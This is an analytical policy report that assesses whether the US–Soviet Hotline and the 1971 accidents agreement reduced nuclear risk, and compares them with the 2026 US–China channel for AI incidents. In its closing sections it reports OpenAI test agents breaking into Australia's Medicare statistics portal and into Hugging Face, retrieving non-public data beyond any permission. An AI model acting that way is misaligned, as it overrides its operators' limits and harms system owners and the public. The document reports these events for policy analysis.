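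The foreign ministry's statement in August was a reply to 41 countries, including the United States, that had called on nuclear states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026) reports that their appeal followed a Chinese test from a nuclear submarine in July, which Beijing had announced to several Pacific countries only hours beforehand. The 41 countries asked for the same notice period as the 1988 agreement, but they also wanted to know the missile's class and planned path. China's disarmament ambassador rejected their appeal and said that geopolitical calculations should not "hijack" his country's goodwill in giving notice.

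On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting nuclear weapons.

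## Did the agreements make nuclear war less likely?

Washington and Moscow have not fought a nuclear war in the more than sixty years since the Hotline opened in August 1963. That is only weak evidence that the agreements helped, so the case for them depends mainly on how governments used them.

### Why sixty years of peace prove little

The absence of nuclear war since the agreements is weak evidence that they reduced the risk, because war was probably unlikely in any given year with or without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk without the agreements would have been 1 per cent a year, independent from year to year. The probability of sixty years without nuclear war would then be 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. If the agreements halved the risk to 0.5 per cent a year, the probability would be 0.995^60, or about 74 per cent.

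Sixty years without nuclear war are therefore only about 1.35 times as likely if the agreements halved the risk as if they did nothing. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the agreements halved the risk at a little over 57 per cent. On the same assumptions, it would take more than 450 years without nuclear war to favour the agreements by 10 to 1.

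| Invented effect of the agreements | Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of sixty years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the risk by half | 1.5% | 40% |
| Made no difference | 1% | 55% |
| Cut the risk by a tenth | 0.9% | 58% |
| Halved the risk | 0.5% | 74% |

Cutting the risk of nuclear war by a tenth would easily justify a teletype line and nine short articles, but the absence of nuclear war is hardly any evidence that the agreements did this rather than nothing. It also doesn't rule out that they increased the risk.

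The risk of nuclear war varied from year to year. It was presumably much higher in October 1973 than in a quiet year, and it may have fallen after 1963 for reasons unrelated to either agreement, such as submarines that could survive a first strike, better satellites and eventually the end of the Soviet Union. The two countries had also avoided nuclear war for the fourteen years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the opening of the Hotline.

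### Three different claims

People who say the agreements reduced the risk of war may mean that they made communication faster, led to fewer accidents, or got the two governments used to cooperating. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

The Hotline made communication faster at first. Leaders' messages took minutes in 1967, compared with hours in 1962. But according to Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, both countries' ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the line by the late 1960s. They write that in all but one case, when leaders used the Hotline, both sides had faster channels available.

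There is very little evidence that the agreements led to fewer accidents. Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, nine years before the two governments promised to maintain their safeguards. Both governments also kept quiet about most of their false alarms, so neither could learn much from the other's mistakes. Officials may have reviewed their safeguards privately because of the 1971 agreement, but the published record shows little sign of it.

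The claim about cooperation is more plausible, because the later agreements on ships and missile tests did build on the earlier ones. Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of the hotline, was nevertheless disappointed. Miller quotes him as writing in 1984 that he had thought of it as a first step, and that it "certainly did not initiate a proliferation of preparatory measures". He was a little too gloomy, since the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the 1988 agreement on launch notices came later. But the order of events doesn't show that one agreement caused the next, because governments worried enough to build a hotline are also likely to want rules for their warships.

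Experts disagree about what a hotline is for. Taylor and Bean's *Close Calls* (2022) examines what people who study and design nuclear hotlines mean by "communication". Deterrence theorists mean convincing an enemy that a state has nuclear weapons and would use them, while engineers who plan nuclear command systems mostly mean moving information reliably from one point to another. Taylor and Bean also cite a 2003 study by Egilsson, who writes that a hotline can be a political symbol that calms public fear of accidental war or shows that two governments are on better terms.

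Whether Kosygin's hotline threat of 10 June 1967 counts as a success depends on how success is defined. An engineer could call it a success because it arrived intact, and a deterrence theorist because Johnson understood it, but someone who wanted the line to calm crises would call it a failure. Taylor and Bean conclude that it is unclear whose premises should decide whether a hotline has been effective. For the narrower question of whether nuclear war became less likely, the most useful test is whether a message led someone to make a safer decision.

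### Cheap insurance

Miller calls the hotline "an insurance policy worth having". He concedes that in some crises it may be neither useful nor necessary, and that leaders can ignore it or use it to threaten and deceive. His argument assumes only that leaders may one day badly need to reach each other and that it will then be too late to build a link.

This is hard to dispute because even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the expense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a link costs $10 million a year and a nuclear war would do $1 trillion of damage, which is surely an underestimate. The link would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of war by one in 100,000, for example from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any cheap precaution. It is a good reason to keep the Hotline, but it doesn't show that the Hotline has ever prevented anything.

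The hotline might not survive a nuclear exchange, so leaders could not count on it to end a war. Miller also quotes a 2014 Chatham House report that argued hotlines work only if each side trusts the person at the other end to want to resolve the crisis. That trust is likely to be scarce in a crisis serious enough to need the hotline. Miller proposes modernizing the link, which would help with damaged cables but would not make the two sides trust each other.

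His survey of later hotlines gives his case some support, because governments have kept paying for them. According to press reports from 2017, American and Russian officers used a line between their air operations centres ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Such frequent use is better evidence that a line is useful than its existence alone, although it concerns aircraft collisions and only indirectly nuclear war.

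The insurance argument fits the 1971 agreement less well. A leader could use the Hotline whenever he wanted, but the duty to notify helped only if the officials who knew about an incident decided to report it. The duty was a weak safeguard because it left room for disagreement about whether to report even a serious accident. Taylor and Bean note that after an American intercontinental missile exploded in Arkansas in September 1980, people disagreed about whether Washington should have used the Hotline to tell Moscow.

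### Were they mainly symbolic?

Sceptics can point out that other channels existed, that the duties were largely discretionary, and that leaders used the arrangements when it suited them. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) provides the most detailed support. It compares the content, tone and urgency of the Soviet messages with the hotline's original purpose, and concludes that Moscow treated it as one diplomatic tool among many.

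The weeks before the war fit this view. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters through ordinary channels in late May 1967, and Kosygin did not answer Johnson's last one. The hotline gave the two governments a fast, private link, but they did not use it while there was time to prevent the fighting.

Simon and Simon even suspect that Kosygin's message on the first day of the war was a diversion that Soviet leaders had drafted in advance to buy time. The message was vague and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the equipment before the war and remarked that the line might soon be needed. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. The message might have been vague because a committee wrote it in a hurry, and Kosygin might have inspected the equipment as an ordinary precaution.

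Leaders can also refuse to answer. Taylor and Bean list an earlier, unofficial line between Moscow and Beijing that ended in 1969, after the Chinese rejected Soviet attempts to make contact during the fighting on their shared border. The line worked, but it did not help during this dangerous clash between nuclear powers because one government did not want to talk.

But Simon and Simon argue in their 2020 article that symbols can change behaviour. They think the hotline is valuable because it lets leaders who distrust each other act for a few days as if they trusted each other. A leader who uses the line behaves in a trusting way and invites the other to do the same, which Simon and Simon call "altercasting". They expect this to work only if both leaders believe they are in a crisis, their messages stay private, and they do not already trust each other personally.

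Kosygin had good reason to distrust Johnson. In February 1965 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam while he was visiting Hanoi, and he didn't reply to the president for the next two years. On 27 May 1967 he wrote Johnson a letter that held the United States responsible for any Israeli attack and threatened to help the victims. Nine days later, over the Hotline, he wrote about "the duty of all great powers" to stop the fighting, and Johnson echoed the phrase in his reply. When the Soviets revealed on 8 June that the leaders were using the line, the White House could have treated this as a breach of confidence but played it down.

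The change in tone was real, but the line may not have caused it. War had broken out between the two letters and the Soviet Union's allies were losing badly, so Kosygin would have had a strong reason to sound cooperative through any channel. Five days later he sent his threat over the same line, so whatever trust it created was fragile. Simon and Simon also studied only the wars of 1967 and 1973, which they chose as crises that the superpowers managed successfully. They defend this as a reasonable way to begin a research programme, but studying only successes can't show whether leaders used the hotline similarly when crisis management failed.

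The best evidence against the sceptics is a smaller episode from 6 June 1967. Soviet newspapers had repeated the charge that American aircraft took part in the attack on Egypt. When American diplomats complained, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told them that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was official policy. Johnson then made the same complaint over the Hotline. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had taken part, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media.

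Washington couldn't see this effect, because Kosygin never reported the result of the inquiry and American diplomats went on rebutting the charge. Still, the episode comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same complaint went through two channels and got a serious response through only one. The sender may explain the difference, since a president is harder to dismiss than a chargé d'affaires. The stakes were also well short of nuclear war, although Johnson blamed the false reports for mob attacks on American embassies and for seven Arab countries breaking off relations.

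The Hotline therefore seems to have been more than "mainly symbolic". That description fits the 1971 duty to notify better, because there is little evidence that either government changed what it told the other.

### Could the agreements have done harm?

People noticed early on that the Hotline could carry threats. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ During Six-Day War* (1968) relayed a magazine account of a "war of nerves and of wills" between Johnson and Kosygin. An article on History News Network claims that the Soviet threat of 10 June worked as a deterrent and halted Israel's advance into Syria. If so, the line helped Moscow coerce Washington, and that success would encourage leaders to try coercion again.

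Historians dispute this account of Soviet aims. Simon and Simon agree that Kosygin's gamble succeeded, but they credit the peaceful outcome mainly to the Americans, who stayed calm and made no counter-threat. Leaders have also never needed a hotline to make threats. Brezhnev sent his gravest one through his ambassador in October 1973.

The Hotline's speed also meant that leaders could have to act before information arrived through slower channels. On 10 June 1967 Moscow told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to find out informally how the United States would respond if Soviet forces intervened. He raised the question over lunch with Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat. By then Johnson and Kosygin had exchanged their most dangerous messages. If that morning's exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leadership would have had to decide whether to fight without knowing what Sedov was about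 to learn. This is the most convincing criticism of the Hotline. Few leaders under that sort of pressure would wait for the result of an informal inquiry, even though a written message leaves them free to do so. Johnson answered Kosygin's threat in 34 minutes.

Whether the agreements made people complacent is harder to assess. Taylor and Bean worry that hotlines may give "the appearance, but not the fact" of control over a crisis, a phrase they borrow from research on public alerts for abducted children. They cite Egilsson's finding that when officials proposed adding voice to the Hotline in the 1980s, many people in the State Department thought it already carried voice. If diplomats overestimated the Hotline, the public probably did too, and may have felt less need to demand restrictions on the weapons themselves. However, within eight months of signing the 1971 agreement, the two governments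 had agreed to limit missiles and missile defences, so the agreement evidently did not stop them from attempting the harder task of limiting weapons.

The Republican Party (1964) made the charge about allies in its election platform, accusing the Democratic administration of alienating them by opening a hot line first with "a sworn enemy rather than with a proven ...". The party also compared the administration's wider policy to the path that began at Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938. The charge about allies had some basis, because Britain had hinted in 1963 that it would like to join the link and the Americans had been unenthusiastic.

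But a government most needs an emergency line with a rival it might fight by mistake. Kennedy could already telephone the British prime minister. Miller's list of later hotlines includes a Moscow–Paris line from 1966 and a Moscow–London line from 1967. France was distancing itself from NATO and may have wanted a line partly to show its independence, but Britain had no such motive. The British government would hardly have set up its own line to Moscow if it had thought such a line was a betrayal. The 1971 agreement did not lead Washington to put the Soviet Union ahead of its allies in practice either. After the false alarm of November 1979, NATO governments received a much fuller explanation than the Soviet Union did.

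### What better evidence would look like

The most direct evidence would be records of what a leader intended to do before a message arrived and what he did afterwards. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which leaders used the Hotline during the Cold War, but researchers can easily access the messages from only one, the Six-Day War. Even for that war, the 1968 magazine account reported five uses, while Simon and Simon found nineteen messages between the leaders and one retransmitted telegram. They also say that very little is known about how the Soviet messages were written, though the Politburo probably discussed most of them. The available records include Kosygin's messages but little about the alternatives he had.

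Researchers could also compare rivals that have hotlines with rivals that don't, but governments tend to set up hotlines where they fear a war. According to Taylor and Bean's list, India and Pakistan have had a line between their heads of military operations since 1990. They still fought the Kargil War in 1999 and came close to a larger war in 2002, and Miller describes how American diplomats stepped in both times. The United States and China had no leaders' hotline until 1998 and avoided war for decades without it. A comparison of these two pairs that didn't account for the existing risk of war would suggest that hotlines are dangerous.

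A fairer study would match rivals with similar disputes and forces. It would have to count how often crises escalated, since no rivals have fought a nuclear war. It would also need to check whether each line worked and anyone answered. Taylor and Bean note that India and Pakistan have repeatedly suspended and resumed their links as relations changed, so the date of an agreement is a poor guide to whether the two sides could talk.

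Simulations avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly choose which teams get a hotline. Taylor and Bean recommend simulated exchanges for testing new hotline designs, partly because governments keep many real records secret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of simulated crises escalate without a hotline and 20 per cent with one. Researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That many games would be manageable with students but hard to arrange with senior officials.

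Players in a game know that nobody will die, so the results would be weak evidence about the yearly risk of a real war. Games could be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether players misread a typed message less often than an interpreted telephone call. A game could also test whether a notice sent two minutes into a false alarm calms or frightens the government that receives it, which Soviet officers had no way of knowing in September 1983.

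## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. They also agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The public texts do not define an incident, name the offices at either end of the channel or state when one side must warn the other. So far, neither government has published anything like the annex that made the 1963 Hotline work.

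### A first attempt that lapsed

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), President Xi Jinping seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between the capitals. The two leaders authorized talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, which published China's account of the meeting, names the chairs as Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council.

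The Geneva meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced technology to China. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to be suspicious, since Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time.

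The two delegations may also have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate had done. The Americans treated it as a specialized discussion of national security and technology.

Biden and Xi nevertheless reached one understanding when they met in Lima, Peru, that November. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower wording, a government could let AI sort the data from its radars and satellites as long as a person still made the decision. The false alarms of 1979,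 1980 and 1983 all arose in warning systems, which that wording does not cover.

The Lima understanding did not create a channel, and the Geneva talks did not outlast Biden's presidency. Asia Society attributes the end of the talks mainly to how the American side had staffed them, and adds that the State Department post involved also disappeared. Sullivan recalled that he advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem very interested. The Hotline avoided this problem because its operators stayed at their posts when the presidency changed hands.

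A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China refused Moscow's calls during the 1969 border fighting. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They point to talks between the US and Chinese militaries under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such contacts if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some benefit. But routine meetings are easier to sustain than calls in a crisis, so the maritime talks are better evidence for the new dialogue than for the incident channel.

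American interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reopening an emergency channel. One told reporters its form was "yet to be determined". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

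### The announcements of 25 and 26 September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed the risks of uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and cyberattacks by groups outside government. Neither government would have ordered such events, so the plan resembled the 1971 agreement's rules on accidental and unauthorized use more than the general-purpose line of 1963.

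The White House published its account late on 25 September, in *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China published its own the next day. Each account has one sentence about a channel for incidents. In the American version, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, the two countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same wording, except that it says "AI incidents". Officials evidently negotiated the sentence but could not agree on what to call the technology.

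"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. He dislikes the usual term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new name for "the applicable emerging technologies". In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording".

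Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so someone might read the American sentence as excluding most of today's AI. Trump clearly means AI in general, and the difference in vocabulary could be harmless, but a one-line definition would ensure that nobody at a duty desk has to work out the meaning during an emergency.

The texts also differ slightly on the date of the dialogue's next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Korea Times took this to mean the meeting that Trump and Xi planned for that month in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. However, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said that American and Chinese representatives would meet about AI within the next month, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails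 ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

According to China's account, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (News India Times, 2026) reported that Xi had called for better arrangements of this kind at the White House on 24 September. Xinhua lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel and does not connect them. If an AI-controlled military drone strayed towards a foreign ship, officers could plausibly use either the AI channel or the arrangements in the memorandum.

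### What Bessent added on 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

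The word "serious" is the closest either government has come to publicly stating a threshold for notification. It suggests that Washington does not want to be notified of every minor incident, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. But Bessent described notification as something each side could do, and Sputnik's summary mentions no obligation to do it.

Bessent also described the channel as unfinished. In Sputnik's summary, the two countries were still "establishing" it, and two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) called it a "proposed channel". EconoTimes is a weak source, but its description agrees with Bessent's. There is no public evidence that anyone has sent even a test message over the channel.

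The planned exchange on testing could be more useful than it sounds. The United States and the Soviet Union rarely discussed how they made their weapons safe. Comparing ways to test a model before release would reveal less than describing the model itself. But a good test can also reveal what its designers fear, and both governments may prefer to keep that private.

### Shenzhen and the understanding about military decisions

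Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they met Vladimir Putin and announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Afterwards Trump told NBC News that they thought at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, which carries the Reuters report, includes two other versions from the same interview, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

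These are three different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, because that is a military decision. The second would let the drone act alone as long as the action was not a major one. The third would let software choose every target in a campaign, as long as a general had approved the campaign as a whole. It would be unfair to read a television interview as closely as a treaty, but we can't tell from Bessent's which version the presidents meant.

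Xi used similar language at the White House in September, when he said the two countries should ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His statement loosely supports Bessent's account, but it concerns developing AI rather than ordering an attack with it.

If Bessent is right, the understanding goes well beyond the one in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It would be hard to check, however, because a satellite photograph of a missile base cannot show whether a person or a program picked the target. American plans also point towards more autonomy. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Humans could still be involved under such a command, but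 one officer can give less attention to each drone as the number of drones grows.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a formal session. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the "next exchange". No account of a separate meeting of officials has surfaced, though they could have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi could talk again in December, when the United States is due to host the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

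### The channel beside the texts of 1963 and 1971

ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, called the plan a "nuclear-hotline-style" channel. Greer made the same comparison, although ABP Live reports that he referred to the "red zone" between the Kremlin and the White House. On most points, there is still too little to compare between the plan and the hotline.

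| Point | 1963 memorandum | 1971 agreement | US–China channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | Signed agreement of nine articles | Nearly identical sentences in two separate government statements |
| Terminals | Teleprinters in both capitals, joined by cable and radio | "Primary use" of the Hotline for urgent messages | No public details |
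| Responsible agencies | Each government arranges delivery to its leader | None named; a joint commission from December 1972 | None named in either statement |
| Notification threshold | An undefined "emergency" | For urgent notices, an event that "could create a risk" of nuclear war | An undefined "incident"; Bessent speaks of serious ones |
| Duty or option to notify | Option | Duty, once an event meets the threshold | No duty in either statement |
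| Testing | Link must work continuously; hourly tests in practice | None of its own | No public details |
| Consultations | Technical agencies settle operating questions | When both sides agree | A dialogue on risks and benefits |

The September announcements are much closer to the Soviet acceptance of the Hotline on 5 April 1963 than to the memorandum that followed on 20 June. Diplomats took those 76 days to agree on the details. The same interval from 25 September would end on 10 December, so the lack of a published text in late November is not a sign of failure. Having no text by the spring would be a worse sign.

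The weak legal form is probably the least of the problems. The 1971 agreement was a proper treaty, yet the two governments mostly kept quiet about their false alarms. The much shorter 1963 memorandum led to a working line within eleven weeks because it listed the equipment and stated who would supply it. A signature would make the AI channel harder to abandon when an administration changes, which matters after what happened to the Geneva talks, but it would do little good without an office at each end.

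A bigger problem is that most governments, as Greer pointed out, have no AI department, so it isn't obvious whom to call. In 1963 this was simple because the message went to the head of government. Few AI incidents would justify waking a president, and the wrong ministry might not recognize a serious one. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with several technology and planning agencies attending. In 2026 the American officials explaining the channel in public have been the treasury secretary and the trade representative. Perhaps this only reflects who was handling the wider negotiations with China, but neither office is a natural place to report an urgent AI incident.

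The new arrangement looks stronger than the old ones only on consultation. The 1963 memorandum provided only for technical contacts, and the 1971 agreement allowed either side to decline to talk. The United States and China announced a dialogue along with the channel, so officials can work out what counts as an incident before one happens. So far, though, they have published a date for only one exchange.

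### What each side expects

Neither president intends to slow AI down. Before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times. ABP Live reports that both leaders have resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down. After Shenzhen Trump told a Fox News reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

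Washington also refuses to share its technical lead. Greer called advanced American chips "crown jewels" and said they had not been part of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to these chips, including access through rented computers in other countries. Beijing sees this as the same policy its delegation complained about in Geneva.

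This competition need not ruin the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles throughout the 1960s and still tested the Hotline every hour. A warning channel does not require either side to stop anything, which is probably why the United States and China could agree on one even though both are so opposed to slowing down. But they will be reluctant to send a warning that reveals what an unreleased model can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

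Analysts don't yet agree on what the channel is for. Triolo expects one likely trigger will be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face. A similar intrusion into a Chinese company would clearly meet Triolo's test, but it might not meet Chan's if nobody was hurt and little money was lost.

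Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents during research. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. That seems right, but it would mean connecting the AI channel to the existing leaders' line, and neither government has said it will do so.

Expectations for the dialogue are low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He believes China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept restraints. He still sees some value in talks as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each government explained which risks worry it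 and what it can do about them at home.

Chinese specialists are similarly cautious. One scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow subjects, including communication about incidents. Another proposal, published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would begin with misuse of AI by criminals and other non-state groups. This overlaps with the cyberattacks Bessent mentioned before the summit, so it may be the easiest place to start. It also avoids the harder subject of accidents inside each country's own laboratories.

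The Chinese experts worry most that an AI incident will be misread. In a separate text, Tsinghua CISS warns that a rival could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation, and the scholar in the newsletter fears the same about malfunctions. Bessent's remarks show how this could happen. In the CNBC interview where he announced the understanding on military decisions, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". The Hugging Face intrusion, carried out by agents built on American models, had already disproved this. An official who believed Bessent's claim would probably mistake a Chinese company's accident for an attack, and would be hard to persuade otherwise when Beijing called to explain.

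## Which parts of the nuclear arrangements would work for AI accidents?

A tested channel, a right to ask questions and a regular review would need few changes to work for AI accidents. A duty to report one's own accidents is harder to apply to AI, because private companies run most of the systems and a government can report only what it knows. In an accident in Australia in June 2026, for example, most of the delay came from weak monitoring and the company's decision to wait, and a line between governments could not have changed either.

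### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an internal AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. While researching medical spending, the agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

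The damage seems to have been slight. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records. But the company noticed the breach only in August, while reviewing old tests after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it told the Australian government on 10 September.

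Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays press reports, puts the gap between breach and notice at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice. The breach happened on 19 June Canberra time, so the gap was 83 days if both dates are Australian. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

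| Stage, in Canberra time | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or by the portal's owners |
| From OpenAI's record to its e-mail of 10 September | At least 29 days | A law with a deadline for reporting |
| From the e-mail until an official read it on 11 September | About 36 hours | A contact point with staff on duty |
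| From the first reading until the prime minister's office heard, about 19 September | About 8 days | Clear rules on whom to tell |

Neither side was watching closely enough to catch the breach in June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

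OpenAI chose the second delay because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected. The company had access to senior people, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a report in Guardian Australia, the breach did not come up, although OpenAI had known about it since August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon's later view that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now promises immediate notice with regular updates, and says it would support a law requiring companies to report breaches.

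When OpenAI did write, it used an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. A weekend then passed before the agency began testing whether the weakness was real. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the e-mail.

A line between Washington and Canberra could have shortened only the last nine days of the delay, and only if Washington had known about the breach. If American law had required OpenAI to tell the US government within three days, and US officials had needed one more day to reach a staffed desk in Canberra, Australia would have heard by 16 August, 34 days before the prime minister's office did. The reporting law would account for 25 of those days and the staffed desk for nine. The breach would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days.

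### From military hotlines to company reports

Proposals to borrow from the Cold War predate the accidents of 2026, and the early ones mostly concerned relations between states. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, published a report on hotlines and global catastrophic risk in January 2023.

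*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) brought AI companies into the discussion. It reports on a workshop whose participants recommended crisis hotlines and the sharing of incidents, among other measures. OpenAI's geopolitics team hosted the workshop with a research group at Berkeley, so the company already knew of the idea of sharing incidents by August 2026.

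Work from 2025 and 2026 tends to start with what companies report to their own governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a system for reporting harmful events would narrow the gap between what industry and government know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other. The Australian dates support putting the domestic rules first.

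### Safeguards and notices

Article 1 of the 1971 agreement left each government to decide which safeguards its nuclear weapons needed. An AI version could commit each government to requiring developers to contain the agents they test, monitor them and keep the ability to stop them. Kennedy could order locks for nuclear weapons because his government owned them, but a president would need a law or the company's consent to get similar safeguards at OpenAI.

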